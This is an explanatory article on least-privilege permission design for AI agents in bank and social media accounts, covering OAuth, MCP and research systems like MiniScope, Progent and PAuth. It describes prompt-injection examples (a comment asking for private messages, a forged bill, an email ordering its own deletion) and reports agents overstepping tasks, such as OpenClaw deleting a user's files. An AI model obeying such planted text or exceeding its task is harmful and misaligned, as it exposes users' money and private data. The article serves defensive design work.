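# Least-privilege design for AI agents that act in users' bank and social media accounts

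## How an AI agent gets into a user's accounts

An AI agent is software built on a language model that can take actions to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Several companies now offer agents that work inside a person's own accounts, including bank and social media accounts. Under least privilege, a long-standing rule of computer security, a program should have only the permissions it needs for its task. A permission is a right, recorded in some system, to perform a given kind of action on a given object. The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary app, mostly because nobody knows the agent's task until the user types it.

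Suppose a user wants an agent to pay an electricity bill of 84.20 from her current account and answer the comments on her latest social media post. The same bank login also gives access to her savings, and her social media account also holds her private messages. Each task requires only a small part of the account, and how exposed the rest is depends a good deal on how the agent gets access.

People can connect both their bank and social media accounts to Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States in September 2026. They can link bank accounts through Plaid, a company that connects financial accounts to other firms' apps (McGuirk, *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, 2026). According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), their Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts connect automatically if those accounts are in the same Accounts Center.

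### From a request to a tool call

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) acknowledges this and offers a working definition based on the use of external tools to pursue a goal for a user. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism as a model that calls tools in a loop. A tool here is ordinary software with a name and inputs for the model to supply, such as a program that searches a mailbox or sends a payment.

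A second program, which developers call the harness, runs the model in a loop. It gives the model the user's request and a list of the available tools, with a description of what each one does. The model then generates text. If that text is formatted as a tool call, with the name of a tool and values for its inputs, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* prints a complete call, in which the tool is `search` and the only value is "otters". To pay the electricity bill, the agent might call a tool that finds the bill in the user's email, then one that lists her accounts, then one that makes a payment, with the payee, amount and source account filled in.

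The model picks a tool by the same process that produces its sentences. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the same request can lead to different tool calls on different runs because generation involves random sampling. But the model only produces text, which other software turns into an action on the account, so there is always a point where software could refuse.

### Browser, password or token

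The most general way into an account is browser control, in which the agent reads pages, clicks and types in a web browser much as a person would. If the user has already logged in to her bank in that browser, the bank's website treats the agent's clicks as hers. This works on almost any site and needs no cooperation from the service, although some services object. The restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

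An agent that controls the user's browser can do anything the user could do in the same session. The page for paying the electricity bill is only a few clicks from the page for emptying the savings account. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to write security policies about clicks and keystrokes, since a click carries no information about its effect. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials (whatever proves to a service who is asking, such as a password, a logged-in session or a token). This protects the user's accounts, but it also prevents the agent from paying the bill.

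A user can also give the agent her password so that it can log in by itself. The agent then has the same access as it would in her browser, and it can start a new session at any time. Banks object to this practice, and engineers were listing its drawbacks long before there were agents. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, notes that a user who shares her password can't limit an outside program to part of her account or to a period of time, and can't shut out one program without changing the password for all of them. Some products keep the password away from the model. Meta, for example, describes a secure store from which Muse can use a login without seeing it. This makes the password harder to leak but doesn't limit what the agent can do once it has logged in.

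The remaining route is a programming interface (API), which many services offer and which lets the agent work without the web page or the password. An API is a set of requests that a service accepts from other programs, such as "list the comments on this post". The agent sends each request with a token, a string of characters that the service issued to that program to give it limited access.

One product can combine all of these methods. Muse can open a browser, use stored logins and connect to apps with a level of access that the user picks. McGuirk lists four Plaid products behind the Muse connection (Transactions, Investments, Liabilities and Balance), and none of them makes payments. A user who wanted Muse to pay the 84.20 bill straight from her current account would apparently need another way in. The obvious one is the browser, where the limits are weakest.

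### How OAuth issues a token

OAuth is the standard way for a person to let a program use part of her account on another service. Hardt gives the example of someone who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site without giving the printing service her password. The most common form of OAuth works as follows, with the comment-answering agent in place of the printing service.

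1. The agent's software sends the user's browser to the social media service's authorization page. The request includes the software's identifier, the access it wants and an address for the return trip.
2. The user logs in on the service's own page, so the agent never receives her password. The service asks whether she grants the access, and she agrees or refuses.
3. If she agrees, the service sends her browser back to the return address with a short-lived code. The standard recommends that the code expire within ten minutes, and it forbids a second use.
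4. The agent's software sends the code directly to the service, along with proof of its own identity where it has any.
5. The service checks the code and the return address, then issues an access token.
6. The agent's software attaches the token to each later request, and the service checks the token before it complies.

The access in the first step takes the form of scopes. A scope is a named bundle of permissions that a service grants to an outside program, and it is sent as a short string. One service might have a scope for reading comments and another for writing them. The service can grant less than the program requested, but it must then tell the program what it granted.

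The service defines the scopes, and neither the user nor the agent's maker can divide them further. If a social media company puts replying to comments and reading private messages in one scope, the user can't grant the first without the second. Meta runs servers through which outside agents can reach its apps. The user selects apps on a consent screen and can later set each one to Read or Manage. Replying to comments presumably requires Manage, which would also allow everything else that setting covers.

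Access tokens also expire. In an example response in the standard, the token lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour. But the service may also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens with the same or narrower scopes. The software can therefore keep its access until someone revokes it, well after the bill is paid.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

Most users see only a connector, a ready-made link between an agent and one service that supplies the tools for that service and handles the authorization. Hutchinson's *Meta expands Muse agent connections, launches Muse for Mac* (2026) describes one example: outside developers can apply to link their apps to Muse and may be listed in its directory, where users connect their own accounts.

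Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The service, or someone else on its behalf, runs an MCP server that lists tools and carries out calls to them. The agent contains an MCP client that sends the calls. The same server can work with many agents. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the level at the start of the year. This is the company's own figure and counts downloads rather than people, but the protocol is clearly in wide use.

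The Model Context Protocol (MCP) bases its access control on OAuth. Under its *Authorization* specification (2026), a protected server refuses any call made without a token, and the refusal should include the scopes that the call requires. The client then opens a browser so that the user can authorize those scopes. If a later call needs more scopes, the server refuses it and the client asks the user to authorize a token that includes them.

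The MCP specification cites the principle of least privilege and recommends that clients request only the scopes they need, but it doesn't require them to. Authorization itself is optional in MCP. If a server refuses a request without specifying any scopes, the client falls back on requesting every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal, but this depends on the server's developer. When a client later needs more access, it requests the old scopes along with the new ones so that earlier functions keep working. An agent that answers comments on Monday and is asked to tidy up a profile on Tuesday will therefore tend to end up with both sets of permissions.

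### What goes wrong

The simplest failure is that the agent misreads a harmless request, without any attack. For example, it pays last quarter's bill a second time, sends the wrong amount, or answers the comments under the wrong post.

An agent can also understand the request and do more than the user asked. It might move money from savings when the current account is short, or delete hostile comments when asked only to answer friendly ones. Axios mentions Summer Yue, a Meta employee who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email; it then deleted files from her Mac. Misreading a request and overstepping it are hard to tell apart, because users rarely spell out everything they don't want.

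In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in a page, message or file, and the agent wrongly follows it as an instruction. In the direct form, the person typing to the agent supplies the malicious text. The indirect form, in which the agent comes across somebody else's text during its work, matters more here. A stranger could comment on our user's post that any assistant reading this should copy her latest private messages into a reply. An agent whose task is to read the comments can't avoid that one. A fake electricity bill could also arrive by email with the attacker's account number on it and a hidden line marking it as urgent.

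The Frontier Model Forum traces prompt injection to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that an agent would lose too much usefulness if it ignored every instruction that didn't come from the user, because it learns to use a tool by reading the documentation, which consists of instructions. In their example, a user asks for a summary of one entry in a software project's issue tracker, and the agent finds that the entry depends on another and summarizes both. A user would want this, but it works by the same mechanism as prompt injection. The two differ in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents can't reliably tell where an instruction came from.

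A thief can steal an agent's credential without tricking the agent into doing anything wrong. MCP clients send bearer tokens, which anyone who possesses them can use, according to the IETF standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (2012). These tokens may be stored somewhere other than the user's device, and a thief could break in and take them from there. Replit, a company whose agent builds apps, stores the Plaid token of each person who links a bank account.

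Limiting an agent's permissions caps the damage when the model misreads a request, oversteps it or follows a planted instruction, but doesn't prevent these errors. Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection that achieves little against an agent with narrow tools can lead to stolen data when the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. If the agent can pay only the electricity company, and no more than 84.20 in total, a misread bill costs the user at most 84.20, paid to a company she already deals with. If the agent had her full banking session, the same mistake could reach her savings. A limited grant does somewhat more against theft, because an agent that never held the password can't leak it, and the user can revoke one token without disturbing anything else.

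Developers also train models to resist injection, which helps but doesn't work every time. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if such a safeguard refuses correctly 99 percent of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1 percent. By contrast, an injected instruction can't make an agent use a permission it doesn't have. Limiting permissions still leaves a nontrivial risk in the social media errand, because an agent that can only reply to comments on one post can still publish something vile under the user's name if a stranger's comment steers it.

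## What least privilege means

The usual wording of the principle comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They saw the principle's main benefit as limiting the damage from accidents and errors, but it also simplifies investigations. If money leaves the user's account and only one program could make payments, there is only one program to examine.

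Least privilege relies on two other principles in the same paper. The first is "fail-safe defaults", which means that a system refuses access unless something expressly permits it. Suppose a developer lists what the bill-paying agent must not do, such as touching the savings or changing the password. The bank then starts offering instant loans. Loans aren't on the list, so the agent can take one out. If the developer had listed the allowed actions, the bank would refuse the loan until somebody added loans to the list. Saltzer and Schroeder also note that people soon notice a gap in a list of allowed actions because it blocks something useful, but may not notice a gap in a list of forbidden actions during normal use.

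The other is "complete mediation", which means checking every access to every object. This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, which the bank lacks when an agent works in the user's own browser session, because it can't tell the agent's clicks from the user's. The paper also advises being suspicious of any system that saves time by remembering earlier checks. If the user withdraws a permission at noon and the service is still relying on a check from 11:55, a payment at 12:01 will go through.

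Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles worked best as warnings, not as absolute rules. In their view, a design that breaks one needs careful review to make sure that somebody has dealt with the resulting trouble or that it doesn't matter.

### Permission and authority

The 1975 wording leaves open what counts as a privilege. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a thesis on building secure systems out of programs that don't trust each other, distinguishes two possible meanings, permission and authority. A program's permissions cover what it may do to the objects it can access directly. Its authority covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. In Miller's example, a program called Bob has no permission to write to a computer's password file. But Bob may send messages to Alice, a program that may write to the file and writes whatever text Bob requests. Bob therefore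 has authority to write to the file, even though a list of Bob's permissions wouldn't show it.

An agent may have read-only access to the user's bank account, meaning it can view the contents but not change them, and also a tool for sending messages. It can't move money itself, but it can tell anyone it can message what the user earns, what she owes and which clinic she pays. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this combination of permitted reading and a means of transmission among the main threats to agents. The agent may even be able to change the account indirectly. If it writes to her husband that 500 has to leave the joint account today, and he believes it, he will transfer the money.

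Miller says it is unclear whether least privilege should mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. Suppose the user asks for a message each morning with the previous day's spending. The task needs both read access and a way to send messages, so an agent with those two permissions satisfies least permission. But it has far more authority than it needs, because it can message anyone when it only needs to message the user. I think least authority is what matters to a user, who cares what can happen to her money and secrets rather than which program did the last step.

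Authority is harder to check than permission, because it depends on how programs will behave. Miller's solution is to calculate a larger set that is sure to contain it. Let EA be the authority a program will eventually have, which nobody can work out in general. Let TA be the set of effects that the current map of permissions leaves possible if every program does its worst. Let BA be a smaller set, which also takes into account the known behaviour of some programs. Then

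EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

and any effect that is absent from BA or TA is absent from EA too. TA is easy to calculate but rules out many harmless arrangements, so Miller prefers BA.

For the agent with the morning message, TA includes sending her transactions to anyone. A developer could narrow this authority by putting a small program in front of the messaging tool that passes on only messages addressed to the user. That program's behaviour is simple enough to rely on, so BA no longer includes disclosure to strangers through the messaging tool. The language model's own behaviour is a poor basis for such a limit. Surapani and colleagues assume that models are unreliable judges of what they are authorized to do, and they treat a model's output as a proposal for other software to check.

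### The confused deputy

A program can also use its authority for the wrong person while each part of the system works as its designers intended. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes such a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence to write in that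 directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The customer had no right to access the billing file. But the compiler ran with authority from both the customer and the company, and it had no way to indicate which it was using for a given request. Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse the name of the billing file, but that wasn't the only sensitive file in the directory. It could refuse every file there, but someone with proper access might want output in one of them. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to switch between its two authorities, and soon found that some programs needed more than two.

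An agent that reads strangers' text while holding its user's permissions is in the same position as the compiler. A stranger with no right to the user's private messages can ask for them in a comment, and if this prompt injection works, the agent calls the tool that fetches them. The social media service returns the messages because the agent's token covers them. The agent then posts them in a reply, which the token also allows. Every check passes because the service verifies only that the agent has the user's permission, not whose request it is carrying out. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority.

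The agent's problem is worse than the compiler's. The compiler received a file name in a place meant for file names, and its code did exactly what the programmer wrote, whereas the agent treated a comment it was only supposed to answer as an order. A programmer can rewrite a compiler so that it always uses one permission for statistics and another for debugging, but nobody can currently guarantee that a language model will use each of its permissions only for the purpose the user intended.

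### Authority by default and authority for one act

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and gives the right to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the customer would give the compiler a capability for one output file. He couldn't hand over the billing file, because he would have no capability for it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this property "no designation without authority". Ordinary systems lack it because they separate an object's name from the right to use the object, so anyone who learns the name can pass it to a program that has more rights than they do.

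Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005), in *The Structure of Authority*, show what this does to the meaning of "least". They compare two commands on Unix, a family of operating systems, that both copy one file to another:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the first, the program `cp` receives two names and has to open the files itself. Since the user might type any names, `cp` needs access to all her files. In the second, the command shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat`, which needs nothing else. The task is identical, but the least authority that will do the job is vastly greater for `cp`. (In practice Unix runs both programs with all of the user's authority anyway.)

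Security engineers use the term ambient authority for rights that a program can use by default, whatever it is doing. An agent with a general permission to make payments resembles `cp`. When the user says "pay the electricity bill", the agent works out which payee she means, so its permission has to cover any payee she might have named. In the equivalent of `cat`, she would select the bill in her bank's app, and the bank would give the agent a permission that works once, for 84.20, to that company. An injected instruction to pay somebody else would then fail because the permission wouldn't cover it. The permissions an agent needs therefore depend on how it learns what to act on, and a developer may be able to reduce them by changing that.

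### Five levels in one payment

For an agent, a designer can apply least privilege at five levels, from the list of tools down to what the agent passes on to its helpers. The bill looks like this at each level:

| Level | What the limit covers | The electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent has at all | A tool to find the bill and one to make a payment; none to add payees, borrow or change the password |
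| Invocation | Whether a particular call may go ahead now | One payment, during this task, after the agent has found the bill |
| Argument | The values in the call | The electricity company's account, 84.20, from the current account |
| Data | What information the agent receives | The bill and whether the balance covers it, but not a year of transactions |
| Delegation | What the agent may pass to other agents or programs | A helper that reads the attached bill gets the attachment and no permission to pay |

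A limit at one level can leave the others unrestricted. An agent with only the two tools it needs will still pay a forged bill if it can choose any payee. Restricting the account number at the argument level stops that payment, provided the permitted number comes from a source other than the email containing the forged bill, such as the user's saved payees. Without a limit at the data level, the agent might still collect the user's whole payment history while making a correct payment.

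OAuth scopes cover only part of this. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope such as `files.read` doesn't specify the task's purpose, the permitted recipients, the relevant documents, the number of calls or that access ends when the task is complete. A bare "payments" scope would have the same gaps. The delegation level matters even for a consumer product, where it is easy to overlook, because an agent may well split a job among several others behind the scenes. The survey's rule is that authority should shrink at each handover, so an agent asked only to summarize something doesn't inherit the right to change it.

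### Related principles

Data minimisation means that a program or company should receive only the information it needs for its purpose. It overlaps with the data level in the table, but least privilege also covers actions, because an agent with access to almost no data can still send money. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a design called AgentSandbox. A long-lived agent holds the user's profile and never deals with outsiders. For each task, it creates a temporary agent, which receives only the details the task requires from a separate component and is removed when the task ends. This limits what the temporary agent can leak, and how long it can be misused, if a stranger's text takes it over.

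Separation of duties divides one sensitive act between two parties. Saltzer and Schroeder call their version separation of privilege and compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which takes two keys, so no single accident or deception is enough to open it. An agent permitted only to pay the electricity company could still make a wrong payment on its own. Under separation of duties, the agent might prepare the payment, and the user or an independent program would release it.

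The newer terms "least agency" and "least autonomy" don't yet have settled meanings. Used broadly, they also cover limits on how freely an agent chooses among the actions it may take. For example, two agents may have the same permission to pay any of a user's three regular bills, but one pays the bill the user picks, while the other decides which bills to pay and when. The second has more agency, and so more chances to choose badly.

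*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) uses the phrase differently. It addresses companies that run many agents, where one agent's permissions can combine with another's. The theory draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if their combined reach exceeds a threshold that the company sets and either U can write something that V reads or the two can communicate. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows. This is close to Miller's authority, calculated on the pessimistic assumption that influence may travel along any open path. Parisel presents the result as a way to screen configurations for risk, and doesn't claim that every such path gives one agent command of another.

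### When the task is open-ended

Least privilege assumes that a job has a definite set of needs, which a critic can reasonably deny. People want agents so that they can state a goal without listing the steps. If the user asks an agent to "sort out my bills", nobody knows at the start whether it will need to make a payment, dispute a charge, cancel a subscription or write to a landlord. A fixed set of permissions will either block some of these actions or allow nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that access rules people write by hand in advance quickly become inadequate when an agent's plans change with each new fact.

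The problem is older than language models. *The Structure of Authority* acknowledged that the least authority a program needs changes as the program runs, and that asking the user about every addition would produce too many dialog boxes. It proposed granting authority "just-in-time, not excess authority just-in-case". The agent in the example could start with permission to find bills. Once it finds the one for 84.20, it gets permission to pay that amount to that company, and loses that permission after the payment. "Only what is needed" then has a fairly definite meaning at each step, even if it has none for the whole errand.

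This reply seems right to me but incomplete, because someone or something has to decide that the next step is needed. If the model can obtain a new permission simply by asking, an injected instruction can make it ask. The design in the 2005 paper avoided both this problem and the dialog boxes by treating the user's ordinary actions as grants of permission. When she selects a file, for example, the program receives access to that file alone. A request like "Sort out my bills" is less specific than a click on a file, so some component has to turn it into payees and amounts before anyone can grant a narrow permission. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a gap between what the user intends and what a system can enforce, and find no widely adopted vocabulary for stating an approved purpose in a form that a service could check. If the model that reads her email does the translating, a forged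 bill can influence the permission as well as the payment.

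## Working out which permissions a task needs

Turning a request such as "Pay my electricity bill" into permissions takes two steps. The first is to decide which tool calls the request needs, which takes interpretation, and for arbitrary requests only a person or a language model can do it. The second is to determine which permissions those calls need. This is more mechanical, because many services publish which scopes permit which calls.

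### The smallest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Berkeley and IBM that runs between the agent and the user's services. The agent submits a plan listing the tool calls it intends to make, and the system calculates the smallest set of OAuth scopes that permits them all.

MiniScope uses each service's public documentation, which lists the methods (kinds of request) each scope permits, to determine which scopes are broader than others. If scope B permits everything that scope A does and more, MiniScope places B above A in a hierarchy and treats it as more sensitive. Scope names are a poor guide to how broad they are. For example, Google Calendar's `events.readonly` sounds broader than `events.owned.readonly` but permits fewer methods.

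An obvious shortcut is to take the narrowest scope for each call and add them up. This goes wrong when scopes overlap, and they often do: 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an integer linear program, an optimization problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers and everything else is a weighted sum. Let x(v) be 1 if the agent gets scope v and 0 if it doesn't. Then

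minimize Σ cost(v) · x(v)

subject to Σ x(v) ≥ 1 for each call in the plan, where the second sum runs over the scopes that permit the call, directly or through a scope below them. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits.

Suppose the user's bank offers four scopes, all invented here:

| Scope | Methods it permits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `history` | see balance, list transactions | 2 |
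| `read` | see balance, list transactions, list saved payees | 3 |
| `payments` | see balance, list saved payees, make payment, cancel payment | 4 |
| `full` | all of the above, plus add payee, take out loan, change address | 8 |

To pay the bill, the agent plans to check the balance, find the electricity company among the saved payees and make the payment. Writing h, r, p and f for the four scopes, the problem is to minimize 2h + 3r + 4p + 8f subject to:

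- see balance: h + r + p + f ≥ 1
- list saved payees: r + p + f ≥ 1
- make payment: p + f ≥ 1

The payment condition requires either `payments` or `full`. Since `payments` also satisfies the other two conditions, the solution with the lowest total weight is `payments` alone, with a weight of 4. The shortcut would have picked `history` for the balance, `read` for the payees and `payments` for the payment, for a total weight of 9, and the agent could have read all the user's transactions when the task didn't require it. If the user had already granted `read` permanently for an earlier task, MiniScope would fix r = 1 and add `payments` without removing `read`.

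The cost function is crude because it counts taking out a loan as one method, the same as looking at a balance. A scope that permitted only loans would therefore have a cost of 1 and rank as the least sensitive of all. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute other costs, and a bank would surely have to do so.

Once MiniScope has determined which scopes a task needs, it prompts the user to approve any the agent doesn't already have. The user can allow each scope always, once, or for the current session, or refuse it. MiniScope then checks every call against the granted scopes, without using a language model, and attaches the user's real credentials only to the calls that pass, so the agent never holds the credentials.

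But a model still writes the plan, and the permissions are minimal only for that plan. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event. The email contains a line telling the agent to delete the email after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope requests full access to the user's mailbox. The attack fails if the user finds the request odd and refuses it.

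### How MiniScope performed

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on ten real applications, which were Gmail and three other Google services, Outlook's email and calendar, Slack, Dropbox, Notion and Zoom. Each has between 32 and 247 methods, while the simulated applications in earlier work had at most 20. None of the ten is a bank or a public social network. The researchers had no requests from real users, so they used a language model to generate requests, ranging from single calls to tasks that span three applications.

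As a baseline, MiniScope gave language models the same plans and lists of scopes as its solver and asked for the smallest sufficient set. The proprietary models (GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) found it in 70 to 83 percent of cases, and the open ones (Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B) in 20 to 34 percent. The solver couldn't lose this comparison, because its own answer defined the optimum. When the proprietary models erred, they usually chose too many scopes rather than too few, especially where the hierarchy was deep or the request involved several applications. On requests involving several applications, GPT 5's choices permitted on average 1.12 times as many methods as necessary, and Qwen's 2.19 times. Newer models may well do better, but there seems little reason to use one for a calculation that a solver does exactly. The solver is also faster. MiniScope added 1 to 6 percent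 to an agent's running time, not counting the time users take to answer, whereas asking GPT 5 to choose the scopes could take longer than the task itself.

The researchers used the same calculation to compare what ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the least that their tools needed, and found six that requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. Its other three covered 12 methods instead of 5 for Google Calendar, 32 instead of 13 for Notion, and 44 instead of 25 for Dropbox. Claude's two covered 45 instead of 27 for Google Drive, where the extra scope was optional, and 32 instead of 29 for Notion. ChatGPT's interface presented its Gmail and Calendar connectors as read-only, but their scopes permitted changing and deleting emails and events. These findings are from December 2025, and the companies may have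 changed the connectors since.

To estimate the burden on users, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests with several kinds of user and no real participants. The confirmation rate ranged from 18 to 60 percent, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. This range presumably excludes the user who always chose "Always allow", who had to answer only a few prompts at the start. Asking about every method would produce more prompts, but people prompted on even a fifth of their requests may soon stop reading the prompts.

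MiniScope's main limit, which its designers acknowledge, is that it doesn't stop misuse inside a granted scope. The agent can still call another tool in the same group, or call the right tool with the wrong values. The toy program above doesn't check that the payment is 84.20 or that it goes to the electricity company, so once the user has approved `payments`, a forged bill could lead the agent to send her entire balance to a stranger.

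### Writing a policy for each task

A tighter limit has to cover the values in a call, which change with every task. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers listed the permitted actions and resources for each test task by hand, and the service checked every request against that list. Doing this by hand is impractical for everyday tasks such as paying an electricity bill, so other designs generate the list automatically or try to avoid needing one.

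Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the policy, a list of rules that each permit or forbid one tool under certain conditions. For example, a rule might permit `make_payment` only when the payee is the electricity company and the amount is 84.20. Ordinary code checks each call and refuses anything that no rule permits. The model writes the first version from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen any outside text. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes, and a solver compares the new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P permits, a change from P to P′ is a narrowing when

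A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and it takes effect at once. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. In the researchers' tests, only 6 percent of changes were expansions.

An injected instruction therefore can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed. But the solver checks only whether the set of permitted calls has grown, so it can miss a harmful change that narrows the policy. Suppose the first policy permits a payment to anyone because the user didn't name a payee. The agent finds a forged bill, and the model restricts the rule to the account number on it. This change takes effect without approval because it narrows the policy, and the agent can then pay only the thief. A first policy with no payment rule would be safer, because adding one would count as an expansion and need approval.

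Progent's rules also apply to each call separately. A rule that allows a payment of 84.20 to the electricity company allows that payment repeatedly, unless the model removes the rule after the first one. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on the combined effect of permitted calls among the field's main unresolved gaps.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the services work out which permissions a task needs. In its design, PAuth, the user signs the text of her task so that the agent can't alter it, and each service involved receives a copy. At the service, a language model with no access to outside text translates the task into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software then extracts from the program the exact call the service should expect.

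In the main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Chase doesn't know the balance, so it expects a payment of "the Citi balance divided by four". When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature, and the agent must send both to Chase with the payment. Chase verifies the signature, checks the condition, does the division and accepts a payment of $300. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user about that particular payment.

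PAuth limits both the payee and the amount without needing a separate scope for every combination. Sharma and colleagues distinguish this from general rules such as spending caps, or the limits that the CaMeL system puts on the flow of untrusted data. If the user asks the agent to pay $100, a $500 cap doesn't entitle it to pay $499.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for instance by changing the recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth asked the user about all 634 calls. It let 71 of the 100 tasks through without a question in their original wording, and all 100 after the researchers rewrote the vague ones. One of the vague tasks was "check and update my rent payment", which is how people normally phrase requests. "Pay my electricity bill" would also be too vague, because the amount and perhaps the payee are in an email. The agent could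 look up these details first and submit a more exact task for the user to sign, with the new details highlighted. If the bill is forged, the user would then have to notice that the account number is wrong.

Adoption is another obstacle. Each bank would have to install the software, or have a trusted intermediary run it, and pay for a model to translate each task, which cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents in the tests. Every service involved also receives the whole task. If the user asked for the bill and the comments in one request, the social media company would learn about her electricity bill.

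### Hiding tools and pricing permissions

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, rely on people to describe the tools in advance instead of writing a policy for each task. For every tool, a developer records what has to be true before the agent can use it, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorization it requires. At each step, software looks for the chain of tools to the goal with the lowest score, where

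score = number of tools + λ × total risk

Low-risk tools add 0 to the total risk, medium-risk tools 1 and high-risk tools 4. The operator sets λ according to how cautious the system should be. The agent sees only the next tools in the chain, and a risky tool stays hidden until a trusted step has recorded authorization for it. This method is called risk-aware causal gating. In the bill example, the agent wouldn't see the payment tool until a separate confirmation step had taken place, so it couldn't use the tool to follow a planted payment instruction before then.

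On the paper's own set of simulated tasks, every injection succeeded against a scripted agent that could see all the tools and obeyed any instruction it could carry out. When the software showed only the next tools on the shortest chain, a quarter succeeded, and with the authorization requirement, none did. Seven real language models gave the same result for the last two conditions. The design nearly guarantees this result, since the attacks aimed at tools that it hides. With a badly chosen λ of 0.5 instead of 2, the software also withheld necessary tools in half the tasks that needed a risky one.

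The authors acknowledge that the guarantee fails if attackers can forge the authorization. Some authorizations in the benchmark are also rather generous. For example, reading an email counts as approval to delete it. Once the agent can see the payment tool, the design doesn't restrict whom it pays or how much.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes limiting an agent's extra permissions with a budget, but reports no experiments. The owner gives the agent a small baseline of permissions and sets an outer limit. The agent can get permissions between the two for a limited time, and each one uses part of a budget that refills gradually. In the paper's example, reading uses 1 unit, writing 3 and administering 9. The agent can see these weights, which might counteract the tendency of agents to choose more powerful tools than they need.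 Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa say it is an open question whether language models would respond to the weights.

The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of powers. If φ is the fraction of the combination that the session already contains, the multiplier is

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The example rule forbids any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to make external changes. The value of s is 1.5 when a session has one of these properties and 3 when it has two, at which point the agent can't get the third. A session keeps each property even after the permission behind it expires, because the agent may remember what it read.

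Paying the electricity bill involves all three: an inbox that strangers can write to, a bank balance and a payment. Under this rule, an agent that had read the email and the balance couldn't make the payment in the same session. The user would have to start a new session and supply the payee and amount herself. That might be right for security, but it would remove much of the reason for having the agent. In the proposal, the organization's security team decides which combinations to forbid, and it's unclear who would do this for a private person.

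Any of these designs can end up with the wrong permissions, and the consequences differ:

| Design | Who writes the permissions | What checks each call | If they are too narrow | If they are too broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | A solver, from the agent's plan | A program in front of the service | The agent plans again and the user gets another prompt | Any call within the scope goes through |
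| Progent | A language model, from the user's request | A program between agent and tools | The agent gets an error and tries another way, or requests an expansion | Any call that the rules permit goes through |
| PAuth | A language model at each service, from the signed task | The service | The user decides about the exact call | A wrong call goes through if it matches the faulty translation |
| Causal gating | People, one tool at a time | The platform that hides the tools | The task stops until somebody supplies the authorization | The agent sees a risky tool too early |
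| Elastic least privilege | The owner, within the organization's limits | The issuer of credentials, then the service | The agent spends its budget, then asks the owner | Extra permissions expire, but an excessive baseline remains |

### Results on AgentDojo

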